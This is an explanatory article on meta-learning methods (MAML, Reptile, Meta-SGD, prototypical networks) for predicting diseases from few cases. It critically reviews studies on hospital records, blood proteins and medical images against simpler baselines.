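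Data from different diseases can conflict in the same way. The hormone TSH is usually high when the thyroid is underactive and low when it is overactive, so a network that learns only "ill" or "not ill" across both conditions gets conflicting examples of what a TSH level means. Giving the network a separate output for each disease, which is the usual way to train on many diseases at once, removes the conflict. The sine wave example therefore makes ordinary training look worse than it often is.

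### Cheaper updates and learned step sizes

MAML's outer update takes a lot of computation because changing the starting weights also changes the slope used in the inner step. Accounting for this requires second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope itself changes. First-order MAML leaves them out. It adapts to a disease, computes the gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights, and updates the starting weights with that gradient as if it had been computed there. In the example with diseases A and B, it settles at θ = 1.2 and has a summed loss of 0.47 after one step, which is worse than MAML but much better than joint training.

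First-order MAML, which leaves out the second derivatives, was almost as accurate as MAML on real images. Finn and colleagues tested both on new categories from miniImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, in 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing gives 20%. MAML reached 48.7%, first-order MAML 48.1% and ordinary fine-tuning 28.9%. Leaving out the second derivatives also made the network's computation about a third faster. However, first-order MAML needs separate support and query examples. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) reports that its accuracy dropped substantially when the examples used for scoring overlapped with those used for adapting.

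Reptile, a method from the same paper, needs no query set in training. It takes several gradient steps on one disease, reaching weights θ̃, and then moves the start part of the way towards them:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Here ε is the fraction of the distance that it moves. Every labelled case can then be used for adaptation, which helps when even the source diseases have few cases. With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as joint training, so for diseases A and B it would settle at 3. With two inner steps it would settle at 2.64, and with very many it would approach 2, halfway between the two best weights. If only one adaptation step is allowed, 2 is a much worse starting point than MAML's.

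Reptile did about as well as MAML on photographs. In 5-way 1-shot tasks on miniImageNet, Reptile reached 50.0% accuracy and MAML 48.7% when the network processed all the test images together, so that each could benefit from averages computed over the others. Reptile's accuracy fell to 47.1% when the network classified test images one at a time. Patients mostly arrive one at a time, so accuracy on single images is more relevant to a clinic.

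Nichol and colleagues also offer an explanation for why such similar methods all work. If the steps are small, the average update in each method has two parts. One reduces the average loss, as joint training does. The other moves the starting point so that different batches from the same task produce gradients that point the same way. When they do, a step that helps with five patients also helps with other people who have the disease. With two batches per task, the ratio of the second part's weight to the first's is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile.

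Meta-SGD (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) learns the step sizes as well as the starting weights. In MAML, researchers choose one step size, α, for all the weights. Meta-SGD gives each weight its own α and uses the query loss to update these step sizes along with θ. A weight that should stay the same for every disease can end up with a step size near zero, and one that should change a lot can get a large one. A step size can even become negative, which moves the weight up the slope of the loss. For diseases A and B, a start of 0 with α = ⅓ fits both exactly, because A needs no change and one step moves B to 4.

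Adding a third disease would usually spoil this perfect result, but the extra freedom also helped in experiments. With 20 points from a new sine wave, Meta-SGD had an error of 0.31 and MAML 0.48. On miniImageNet, the difference in their accuracy was within the margin of error in 5-way 1-shot tasks. In 20-way 5-shot tasks, with one step allowed, Meta-SGD reached 28.9% accuracy and MAML 19.3%. However, Meta-SGD has to learn twice as many numbers. A small recurrent network with 41,984 weights would need another 41,984 step sizes, all learned from the source diseases.

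### Prototypical networks compare patients with an average

Prototypical networks adapt without changing any weights. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), who introduced them in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train a network f that turns each patient's data into a short list of numbers, which one can picture as a point on a map. The network learns to place patients with the same label close together. For a new disease, it places the support patients on the map and takes the average position of each class as that class's prototype. The probability that a new patient x belongs to class k is

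p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) ÷ Σ_j exp(−d(f(x), c_j))

where c_k is the prototype of class k, d is the squared distance and the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose two patients with a disease land at (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 0.5), so the case prototype is (2, 1). Two controls land at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the control prototype is (0, 0). A new patient lands at (1.5, 0.5). The squared distance from this point is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the case prototype and 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 to the control prototype. The probability that the new patient has the disease is e^(−0.5) ÷ (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2.5)), or about 0.88.

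That probability is calculated as if the two classes were equally common. If one in a hundred clinic visitors has the disease, the same position on the map means a risk of about 7%, because the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1.

With squared distance, the method separates the classes with a straight line or flat surface, and Snell and colleagues argue that such a simple rule suits learning from so few examples. The network has already learned the complicated part, the map, from the source tasks. In 5-way tasks on miniImageNet, prototypical networks classified 49.4% of images correctly with one example per class and 68.2% with five. Snell and colleagues got better results when training episodes had more classes than the test tasks, perhaps because a 20-way task forces the network to make finer distinctions.

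A prototype is an average, so it can represent a varied disease poorly. If a disease affects the kidneys in some patients and the skin in others, and the network places these two groups far apart, the prototype falls between them. A patient with the skin form could be nearer to the controls' prototype than to the disease's. Using several prototypes for each disease would help, but somebody would first have to sort five patients into subtypes.

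Rafiei and colleagues classify MAML and its relatives as optimisation-based methods and prototypical networks as metric-based ones. Their remaining group, model-based methods, has no separate rule for adapting to a new task. The network takes both the support set and the new patient's data as input, and learns how to use the examples by training on episodes.

### Why other diseases help

All these methods combine data from the new patients with evidence from earlier diseases, and statisticians have an old formula for doing this. Suppose a blood protein rises in many inflammatory diseases, and researchers want to know its average rise in a new one. Across the earlier diseases, the average rise is 2 units, with a variance of 1 between diseases. The variance between patients with the same disease is much larger, at 10. Five patients with the new disease have an average rise of 5 units.

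Five people are too few to trust completely, and the other diseases are relevant but different. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average:

estimate = k/(k + r) × average of the new patients + r/(k + r) × average of the other diseases

Here k is the number of new patients, and r, the variance within a disease divided by the variance between diseases, is 10. With k = 5, the new patients get a weight of 5/15, or one third, and the estimate is 3 units. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an extreme result towards the general average. Actuaries have used the same formula since the 1960s to price insurance for groups with a short history of claims.

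| New patients (k) | Weight on their average | Expected squared error, new patients alone | Expected squared error, weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 33% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 98% | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The gain is large with five patients, small with 50 and negligible with 500. With no patients, the average of the other diseases would have an expected squared error of 1, so most of the accuracy in the top two rows comes from data on people who do not have the disease.

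MAML does something similar. In the example with one weight, a single step for disease A moved the weight 30% of the way from the start to A's best value, which is the same as giving A's own data a weight of 0.3. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) proved that for linear regression, stopping after a few gradient steps gives exactly the same answer as combining the data with a prior (expectations held before seeing the data) centred on the starting weights. Fewer or smaller steps amount to a stronger prior. In a neural network the correspondence is looser, but taking only a few steps still keeps the weights near the start learned from the source tasks.

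The formula gives the new patients more weight as their number grows, but a fixed number of gradient steps does not if the loss is an average over patients. A model trained on episodes with five patients may therefore rely too heavily on its prior when it gets 20. In the sine-wave tests by Li and colleagues, MAML's error on 20 points was 0.71 when its training episodes had five points and 0.48 when they had 20. Snell and colleagues also recommend training with the number of shots expected in use. Meta-SGD, however, classified handwritten characters from five examples better when its training episodes had one example instead of five.

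It is also unclear how much MAML's adaptation step contributes in large networks. Later experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from reusing what the network had already learned to detect.

### Enough source diseases

The formula needs an average and a value of r, and both must be estimated from the source diseases. With only three of them, the estimated variance between diseases could easily be anywhere from a fortieth of the true value to nearly four times it, even if researchers knew each disease's average exactly and the averages followed a bell curve. The five new patients would get a weight of about 1% at the low end, barely affecting the estimate, and 65% at the high end. With 160 source diseases, the weight would lie between about 28% and 38%, close to the correct value of one third.

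A neural network has thousands of such quantities to learn. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) derives an upper limit on how much worse a version of MAML can do on new tasks than on its training tasks. The limit includes the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the second shrinks as the number of query examples per task grows. Going from 20 tasks to 2,000 cuts the first term to about a tenth but doesn't change the second. Limits like this are usually too loose to predict the actual error, but this one explains why a hundred thousand patients with three diseases are a poor basis for meta-learning. Few hospitals have well-labelled data on hundreds of diseases, so some researchers train networks on artificial tables instead.

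### A new disease that resembles them

Shrinkage helps only if the new disease belongs to the same family as the old ones. Suppose the protein's true average rise in the new disease is 8 units, far outside the usual range. With five patients, the weighted estimate would be 4 on average, and its expected squared error would be about 16, compared with 2 for the plain average of those patients. With 50 patients, the weighted estimate would still have the larger error, 1.1 compared with 0.2.

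With five patients, the break-even point is a true value 2 units from the source average, twice the typical difference between diseases. If disease averages follow a bell curve, about 95% of diseases from the same family would fall within that distance. The five patients' data can't reliably show that a disease is one of the other 5%, because patients vary so much that an average of five could come from either a typical disease or a very unusual one.

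In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in experiments with photographs. As they trained on episodes, accuracy on new pictures of the training categories could rise while accuracy on new categories fell. They also compared three ways of training the same kind of network on miniImageNet. In 5-way 1-shot tasks, prototypical networks trained only on episodes reached 53.8%. An ordinary classifier, trained on all the training categories at once and then used to compare new images with class averages, reached 58.9%. Training this classifier further on episodes raised accuracy to 63.2%.

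Episodes therefore seem to tune a model closely to the kind of task they contain, which helps only when the new task is of that kind. On another collection, where the new categories came from different broad groups than the training categories, the extra episodes added 0.6 points with one example per class and nothing with five. That collection also has over five times as many training categories, so the difference in groups may not fully explain the small gain. Chen and colleagues expect meta-learning to do best when the training categories cover the range of the new ones.

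Meta-learning is therefore safest for a hospital to use on a new disease when the model was trained on related diseases. A model trained on autoimmune conditions has a fair chance of working on another autoimmune condition, but a much lower chance of working on a rare poisoning.

### Labels that mean the same thing

The labels in the support set must follow the same definition that the query set and doctors use. Suppose the five support cases of sepsis are labelled by the older definition, but doctors judge the model's predictions by the newer one. Even if the model adapted well to those cases, it would learn to detect fever and a fast pulse rather than failing organs.

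Case definitions that vary among the source tasks do a different kind of damage, by making the source diseases less helpful. If some hospitals count anyone with a billing code as a case and others count only patients whose files a specialist has read, the tasks will differ more than the diseases do. If this doubles the variance between tasks in the protein example, r falls from 10 to 5, and the weight on the five new patients rises from a third to a half. If all the source tasks share the same mistake, the variance does not change, and the starting point carries the mistake over to the new disease.

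If each class keeps the same label throughout training, a model may learn to do well without using the support set. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) explains that the model can memorise which label belongs to which class, and will then fail on classes it has never seen. Experiments with photographs prevent this by shuffling the labels, so a cat may be class 1 in one episode and class 3 in the next. The network then has to use the support examples to tell which label belongs to which class.

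In medicine the labels usually can't be reassigned from one episode to the next, because "case" always means a person with the disease. In most episodes the cases are also sicker than the controls, so a model could score well by flagging anyone who looks unwell, regardless of the support set. Yin and colleagues give another medical example, a system that recommends drugs and treats each patient as a task. It should adapt to a patient's past responses, but it could instead learn to identify the patients in its training data and repeat what suited them. For a new patient it would then be no better than an ordinary model trained on everyone's data.

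They measured the effect by giving each handwritten character a fixed label. In 20-way 1-shot tasks with new characters, MAML's accuracy was 7.8%, against 5% from guessing. They then penalised the information stored in the weights that adaptation leaves unchanged, which pushes the model to rely on the support set. Accuracy rose to 83.3%. On photographs, the same penalty raised accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%, only slightly better than the 41.1% from matching each image to its nearest neighbour.

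The failure is easy to overlook because training scores do not reveal it. In a test on judging the orientation of objects, networks that had memorised the training objects had lower training error than those that had learned to adapt. Scores before adaptation are more informative, because a model that does well on its training diseases before seeing any support patients is not relying on them. Researchers can also shuffle the labels in the support set of a held-out disease. If the predictions hardly change, the model has not learned anything from the few cases.

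## Does meta-learning predict disease from records and blood tests with few cases?

Most of the experiments that made meta-learning popular used photographs, handwritten characters and sine waves. The results on patients are mixed. On hospital records, meta-learning has beaten networks trained on a rare condition alone, but an ordinary network trained on all patients has often done as well or better. On blood proteins, meta-learning has clearly beaten the alternatives researchers tried, although little of its accuracy may come from the few labelled cases.

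### MetaPred: five disorders at one hospital

*MetaPred* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt, using records from Oregon Health & Science University. It covered five disorders with more than 1,000 cases each: mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems short of dementia), Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, dementia and amnesia. The controls for each disorder were patients of similar age with other cognitive disorders, which made the task harder than telling sick people from healthy ones. The model used two years of diagnosis codes to predict the disorder half a year ahead.

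MetaPred is a variant of MAML that adapts on several source diseases together, then predicts a different disease that stands in for the real target. MAML would adapt to one disease and predict the same disease in other people. When the target was mild cognitive impairment, for example, the stand-in was Alzheimer's. The outer update also includes the source diseases' losses, so the network keeps learning from them directly. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the last layers on labelled patient data for the target disease.

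The table gives the AUROC of the better of two network types in each row. The ordinary networks were trained only on patients from the target disease's own dataset.

| | Mild cognitive impairment | Alzheimer's | Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all training labels | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.804 |
| MetaPred, 20% of training labels | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| MetaPred, all training labels | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.834 |

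On two of the three disorders, MetaPred did better with a fifth of the labels than the ordinary networks did with all of them. Of the 1,165 Alzheimer's cases, 80% went into training, so a fifth of the labels still meant about 186 cases, along with some 740 controls. That is far above the usual few-shot limit, so this experiment tested learning from a moderate amount of data.

For Parkinson's, MetaPred with a fifth of the labels only matched a nearest-neighbour method with all of them, which classifies patients by the most similar past patients. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too few labels and the differences between diseases. They also note that Parkinson's symptoms can be easier to recognise. The other four disorders mainly affect memory and thinking, while Parkinson's mainly affects movement, so training on them probably helped the network less with Parkinson's.

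The ordinary networks were not trained on the other disorders, so the table cannot separate the benefit of meta-learning from the benefit of extra patients. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two further baselines, and these comparisons are the paper's best evidence for meta-learning itself. One baseline fine-tuned a network that had first learned a related disease, and the other learned several diseases at once with a separate output for each. MetaPred had higher F1 scores, which combine PPV with the share of cases found, than both baselines on all three disorders. Its lead on mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's was largest when labels were few.

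The gains with all the labels are suspiciously large. With about 930 Alzheimer's cases in training, data from other diseases should help much less than it does with five cases, yet the AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.846. Alzheimer's is a form of dementia, and mild cognitive impairment often comes before it, so many patients probably belong to several of the five disease groups. Zhang and colleagues split the target disease's patients at random but don't describe removing the test patients from the source diseases' data. If some of them stayed in, the network was tested on people it had already trained on.

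### A harder test in intensive care

In January 2026 Zhu and colleagues tested MetaPred on much rarer conditions, as one of the baselines for their own system, KnowRare, which predicts outcomes for intensive care patients whose main diagnosis is rare. From each of two databases, they took the ten least common conditions that had at least ten patients and at least one patient with the outcome. In MIMIC-III, the Boston records, these included fungal infections, Hodgkin's disease, tongue cancer and open neck wounds. Each of the ten conditions had 10 to 13 patients, according to the paper's supplement, for a total of 111, of whom about 19 died within 90 days.

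In MIMIC-III, the models predicted death within 90 days and readmission within 30 days. In eICU, the multi-hospital database, they predicted death in intensive care, the remaining length of stay and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had (phenotyping). The ordinary network in the table is an LSTM, and the figures are AUPRC.

| Task | Ordinary network, rare conditions only | Ordinary network, all patients | MetaPred | KnowRare |
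|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | 0.339 | 0.725 | 0.481 | 0.744 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.370 | 0.693 | 0.394 | 0.716 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.427 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.709 |
| Remaining length of stay | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.176 | 0.206 |
| Phenotyping | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.237 | 0.244 |

MetaPred beat the network trained only on rare conditions in every task, but in both MIMIC-III tasks it did far worse than the network trained on all patients. A likely reason is that death is the same outcome whatever the diagnosis, and failing kidneys and falling blood pressure are warning signs in almost any patient. One set of weights can therefore serve every condition, with little to adapt. In MetaPred's original experiment, the label changed from one disorder to the next.

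This explanation does not cover phenotyping, where the 25 labels are the same for everyone. MetaPred still beat the pooled network there and had the best AUROC of any method, 0.656. It also had the best AUROC for length of stay, 0.525, but no method did much better than chance on that task.

All these scores come from very few patients. Zhu and colleagues put about a sixth of the patients with each condition into the test set, which is about 19 people in MIMIC-III, about three of whom died within 90 days. If they scored the ten conditions together, a random ranking of such a small group would have an average precision of about 0.28, well above the 16% prevalence. The difference of 0.019 between KnowRare and the pooled network on 90-day deaths therefore doesn't show that either is better, especially as KnowRare's score had a standard deviation of 0.051 over five runs. MetaPred's deficit of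 0.244 is harder to dismiss, but it is based on the same few deaths.

KnowRare's clearest gain was in predicting death in intensive care, where its AUPRC was 0.709, compared with 0.636 for the best pooled network, a transformer. The transformer's AUROC was slightly higher (0.770 vs. 0.757). KnowRare also beat APACHE IV, a standard severity score for intensive care, which had an AUROC of 0.701.

### How KnowRare chooses its sources

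KnowRare does not train on episodes, so it is not strictly meta-learning, but like meta-learning it has to choose which other diseases to learn from. It works in three stages.

First, a network learns to predict the next set of measurements for patients with every kind of condition. This needs no labels.

Next, the system builds a map of how conditions relate. It links two conditions if doctors often record them in the same patient, if their patients' vital signs and blood results have similar averages and spreads, or if their patients receive the same drugs. For drugs, the strength of the link is the number of drugs the two conditions share divided by the total number used for either. Another model turns the map into a list of numbers for each condition, and the system picks the conditions whose lists are most similar to the rare condition's.

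Finally, the network trains on patients with the rare condition and the chosen ones. A second network learns to identify each patient's condition from the first network's internal summary and prediction. The first network learns to prevent this, which pushes it towards patterns that hold across the conditions.

Zhu and colleagues removed each component in turn. Removing the selection of similar conditions lowered the AUPRC for death in intensive care from 0.709 to 0.573 and for length of stay from 0.206 to 0.065. Selection mattered less in MIMIC-III, where the readmission score hardly changed without it. Removing the initial pretraining lowered the AUPRC in all five tasks, though often only slightly. The second network had the least consistent effect. Removing it lowered the readmission score from 0.716 to 0.481 but slightly raised the scores for death in intensive care and phenotyping.

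They also varied the share of conditions that the system could learn from. Performance was generally best with the most similar 10–20% and worse with more, particularly in eICU. For length of stay, the best share was 1%, or about two conditions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra conditions mostly add noise for this prediction because discharge depends partly on hospital policy.

The system's choices are hard to interpret. More than 80% of the conditions it chose in MIMIC-III, and 90% in eICU, came from a different chapter of the diagnosis codes than the rare condition. For aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, Zhu and colleagues say that the system mainly chose injuries and poisonings. They find this plausible because toxic exposure can cause the disease. But in the list published with their 2025 preprint, only 4 of the 19 chosen conditions are injuries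 or poisonings, and 5 are diseases of the circulation. The list also names some codes inconsistently. For example, code 991 is "effects of reduced temperature" when it is the rare condition and an infectious disease when it is a source.

The odd choices may have a simpler explanation. The system judges which conditions are similar partly from the measurements and drugs of a dozen patients or fewer, so that judgement is limited by the same shortage of data as the prediction. Zhu and colleagues compared the chosen tenth of conditions with no selection, but not with a random tenth or a specialist's list, so part of the benefit may come simply from learning from fewer conditions.

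The researchers also tested KnowRare on septicaemia, a severe blood infection common enough to avoid the problem of a tiny test set. They gave KnowRare only a tenth of the septicaemia training data and compared it with an LSTM trained on septicaemia alone. KnowRare matched or beat the LSTM trained on all the data at predicting 90-day death, readmission and length of stay. On the other two tasks, the LSTM needed at least three times as much labelled data as KnowRare to overtake it. Unlike the LSTM, KnowRare also learned from patients with similar conditions, so the experiment shows that other patients' data can replace many labels, but it doesn't show that KnowRare is the best way to use that data.

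### Two more trials on hospital data

*User-Adaptive Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Medication Recommendation with Uncertainty Filtering* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) treats each patient as a task. Its system, MetaDrug, predicts which classes of drug a doctor will prescribe at the patient's latest hospital visit. The support set is the patient's earlier visits, which averaged fewer than two per patient in MIMIC-III. MetaDrug adapts to these, then to the three most similar visits by other patients. A filter removes earlier visits that seem unhelpful, such as one for a passing cold.

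In MIMIC-III, MetaDrug reached an AUPRC of 0.752, against 0.714 for the same network without adaptation and 0.734 for the best competing method. In a larger set of 24,881 patients from Kansas, MetaDrug scored 0.533, the network without adaptation 0.493 and the best competing method 0.508. Most of the gain came from adapting to the patient's own visits. MELU, an older meta-learning method designed for recommender systems in general, had the lowest AUPRC in both datasets, behind even the ordinary networks.

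Adaptation also let MetaDrug use the drugs from a patient's earlier visits, while the unadapted network had only diagnoses and procedures. People with chronic illnesses often stay on the same drugs, so copying the last prescription would have been a useful baseline, but Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues did not include it. They also left out patients with only one visit, for whom a doctor has the least history. In MIMIC-III, the share of recommended drug pairs that interact rose from 7.2% to 8.3% with adaptation.

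Li, Lv and Wang (2026), in *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest Based on Time-Series Vital Signs*, trained a network on 4,063 MIMIC-III patients to predict cardiac arrest within the next hour from two hours of vital signs. Its AUROC was 0.957 on MIMIC-III and 0.920 on eICU, and they credit meta-learning for how well it transferred. But they fine-tuned the last two layers on eICU patients and report no score for a network with ordinary training and the same fine-tuning. The eICU result could therefore be entirely due to fine-tuning on local data.

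### ProMeta: two cases and two controls

Li and colleagues' ProMeta study tests learning from far fewer cases. It uses the levels of 2,923 blood proteins in UK Biobank volunteers. Because the researchers could label every volunteer for every disease, one group of people supplied hundreds of tasks. For the test on the 91 diseases that people already had when they gave blood, ProMeta trained on 783 other diseases and used 23 more to tune its settings.

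The network groups the proteins by 333 known biological pathways, such as those involved in inflammation, and learns how the pathways interact. It trains with Meta-SGD, the version of MAML with learned step sizes, and each training episode adapts the whole network. For a new disease, ProMeta adapts only a filter on the proteins and the final classifier, which limits how closely the model can fit the data from four people.

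With two cases and two controls, ProMeta's average AUROC on the 91 diseases was 0.693. The best baseline, a network trained on labelled diseases and then fine-tuned on the same four people, scored 0.556. With sixteen cases and sixteen controls, ProMeta reached 0.722 and beat the best baseline on about 90% of the diseases. On the 122 diseases that appeared later, it scored 0.697 with four people and 0.710 with 32.

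These are large gains over the baselines, but an AUROC of 0.693 is modest. If the scores of cases and controls follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of people without the disease would find only about 28% of those with it. Results were much better for some diseases, with an AUROC above 0.8 for 14 of the 91 with four people and for 25 with 32 people.

The training method seems to matter more than the biology built into the network. Li and colleagues tested a plain network and a standard transformer in place of ProMeta's design, both trained with Meta-SGD, and both still beat every baseline that did not use meta-learning. ProMeta did better than either in nearly all settings, but it performed about as well when it learned its own protein groups instead of using known pathways.

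Two details of the baselines make the lead over ordinary training harder to interpret. The multitask baseline learned only from the few labelled people for the test diseases, not from the 783 training diseases, so it did not test ordinary training on many diseases at once. No baseline trained an ordinary classifier and then compared new people with the average of each class, an approach that Chen and colleagues found beat prototypical networks on photographs.

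### What did ProMeta learn before it saw a case?

Li and colleagues plotted the network's internal summaries of people with and without several test diseases. Cases were already separated from controls before the network had adapted to any of these diseases. They conclude that ProMeta had learned general biological rules rather than memorising its training diseases.

They may be right, but a network that separates cases of a disease from controls before seeing any cases can only be using something the disease shares with the diseases the network trained on. That could be a general signal of illness or age, which would let the network do fairly well by flagging anyone who looked old or unwell. Suppose the cases of a new disease are on average five years older than the controls, and ages in both groups have a standard deviation of eight years. Ranking people by age alone would then give an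 AUROC of 0.67 with no labelled cases.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Increasing the number of labelled people from four to 32 raised the AUROC by only 0.029 for existing diseases and 0.013 for future ones, so ProMeta reached most of its accuracy with four. The same proteins also ranked among the most important for many diseases. For existing diseases, one was the stomach hormone gastrin, which rises in people who take common acid-suppressing drugs. Another, PAEP, comes largely from the lining of the womb, so it could partly indicate age and sex. For future diseases, ProMeta relied on proteins that Li and colleagues describe as markers of physiological stress.

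Other results suggest that ProMeta also learned about particular diseases. For heart conditions, it gave high importance to the protein family that doctors measure to diagnose heart failure, and for future neurological disease, it relied on a known marker of nerve damage. These findings are encouraging but do not show how much of the overall score comes from such proteins.

Li and colleagues could have measured this directly, but they report no AUROC for ProMeta before adaptation and did not shuffle the labels of the four people to see whether the predictions changed. They also had no baseline that used only age and sex, which matters because basic clinical information is hard to beat even with many cases. *Proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for common and rare diseases* (2024) used protein data on 41,931 UK Biobank volunteers to predict 218 diseases, with at least 81 cases of each.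 Models with 5 to 20 proteins outperformed models built on basic clinical information for 67 of the 218.

A general signal of illness could still help decide who needs a check-up. It would be less useful in a specialist clinic, where almost everyone is ill and the doctor needs to know which disease each patient has. MetaPred's controls all had other cognitive disorders, so they were more like the patients in such a clinic.

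The test diseases may also have been less new to ProMeta than they seem. Li and colleagues limited the overlap between a training and a test disease to 75%, measured as the share of patients with either disease who had both. Two diseases with 1,000 cases each could therefore share 857 patients and both be kept. A broad training category with 1,000 cases could include all 500 cases of a test disease, since that overlap is only 50%. The test volunteers were all new to the network, but it could have learned to recognise their disease under a broader name.

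The choice of diseases made such pairs more likely. Test diseases had more than 50 but fewer than 1,000 cases among the volunteers set aside for testing, which excluded any category covering about a fifth or more of the volunteers. The other diseases were used for training and validation. Most training diseases were probably rarer than the test diseases, whereas in practice a rare disease would be the one to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically test truly rare diseases and that ProMeta needs testing on independent data.

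### How many source diseases, and how similar?

Two of the studies varied the sources, and their results at first seem to conflict. When Zhang and colleagues trained MetaPred on source disorders one at a time and then all together, more sources generally gave better predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that adding conditions beyond the most similar 10–20% made predictions worse.

The difference probably comes from which diseases were available. Zhang and colleagues had already chosen a handful of related disorders, so adding one meant adding a close relative. Even among these, changing the source disease could alter the F1 score for mild cognitive impairment by nearly 0.25, with amnesia helping most and Parkinson's least. Zhu and colleagues started with everything from burns to brain tumours, and their best tenth was 27 conditions in MIMIC-III and 19 in eICU. Both results support using as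 many related diseases as possible and leaving out the rest.

Pretraining on one similar disease does not seem to be enough with only a handful of cases. One of ProMeta's baselines pretrained a network on the training disease most similar to the target, then fine-tuned it on the few labelled people. With two cases and two controls, its AUROC was at most 0.556, the best baseline's score. ProMeta's 783 diseases gave it far more variety, but Li and colleagues did not test its accuracy with 50 or 200 diseases, so the number needed is unknown.

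The number of tasks also depends on how researchers define them. In ProMeta, every volunteer could be a case for some diseases and a control for hundreds of others, and everyone had the same proteins measured. Zhu and colleagues assigned each patient to one main diagnosis, which left many conditions with a dozen people each, whose doctors had ordered different tests. More source tasks of that kind would add little. These differences in the data may explain as much of the gap between the studies' results as the learning methods do.

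## Does meta-learning beat simpler methods on medical images?

Meta-learning has usually done worse than ordinary training on medical images. Researchers can compare the two more cleanly with images than with records or blood proteins. They train one network on episodes and another in the ordinary way on the same images, then give both the same few labelled examples of something new. The ordinary network's lead often grows with the number of examples.

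The usual approach is to pretrain a network, then either fine-tune it or train a new classifier on top of the unchanged network. Episodic training is more complicated, so it is worth using only if it gives better predictions.

### Reusing what the network already detects

An image network learns to detect features such as edges, textures and shapes. MAML's inventors designed it to change the whole network quickly for each new task. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2020), Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues tested whether it does. They froze everything but the last layer of a MAML network while it adapted to new categories of photographs, and its accuracy hardly changed. The network was mostly reusing features it already had. If that is all MAML does, ordinary pretraining might supply features that are just as good.

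A year earlier, Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues had reported in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* that ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning outperformed meta-learning when the new categories came from a very different set of images. But all their images were photographs, which still have a lot in common.

### From photographs to skin lesions and X-rays

Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, extended the test to medical images. They trained every method on the everyday photographs of miniImageNet, using the same small network, and tested it on four collections chosen to be less and less like those photographs. In order, these were pictures of diseased crops, satellite images, which have no perspective, close-ups of skin lesions, which do not show a natural scene, and chest X-rays, which also have no colour. *Interpretable Cross-Domain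 Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still uses this benchmark, and describes the skin collection as 10,015 images of seven kinds of lesion.

Each test task had five classes, with 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class and another 15 per class to classify. Every method was tested on the same 600 tasks per setting. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the two medical collections, where random guessing would average 20%.

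| | X-rays, 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots | Skin, 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, new classifier | 21.8 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 47.2 | 50.9 |
| Prototypical networks | 24.1 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 39.6 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| MAML | 23.5 | 27.5 | – | 40.1 | 52.4 | – |
| Ordinary pretraining, new classifier | 25.4 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary pretraining, all weights fine-tuned | 26.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 66.5 |

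Fine-tuning beat both meta-learning methods in every column. On skin lesions, its lead over prototypical networks grew from 8.5 points with five examples per class to 14.5 with fifty. Prototypical networks did only slightly better on skin lesions than an untrained network with random weights. Every method did poorly on X-rays, and with five examples per class even the best was only a few points above guessing.

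Guo and colleagues report an average deficit of 12.8 points for meta-learning across all four collections, which overstates the gap for the better methods. Prototypical networks averaged 59.8% and full fine-tuning 67.2%, a difference of about 7 points. MAML's published average of 38.8% is misleading because it counts as zero the four 50-shot tests on which the method ran out of memory. On the eight tests MAML completed, it and prototypical networks both averaged 58.1%, while fine-tuning averaged 64.5%.

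Guo and colleagues' explanation is that training on episodes fits a network too closely to the kind of task found in its source images, which agrees with the *Meta-Baseline* experiments. Reusing pretrained features also looks less sufficient on medical images than on photographs. With 50 examples per class, a frozen pretrained network scored 96.6% on photographs of diseased crops, and fine-tuning all its weights added only one point. On skin lesions, fine-tuning added nine points, more than the frozen features had gained over random ones.

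The experiment is limited because a hospital classifying skin lesions would not choose a ten-layer network trained only on everyday photographs, and because tasks with 20 or 50 examples per class are well above the usual few-shot limit.

### Meta-learning with fine-tuning added

Several teams combined meta-learning with fine-tuning. Cai and Shen (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning*, put fine-tuning inside each training episode so that the network learned starting weights suited to fine-tuning. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, giving both methods extra training images made by cropping, flipping and recolouring the labelled ones. With five examples per class, the meta-learned network did better on diseased crops (96.1% against 92.2%) and satellite images (87.1% against 82.7%), but worse on skin lesions (53.0% against 61.8%) and X-rays (26.8% against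 31.6%).

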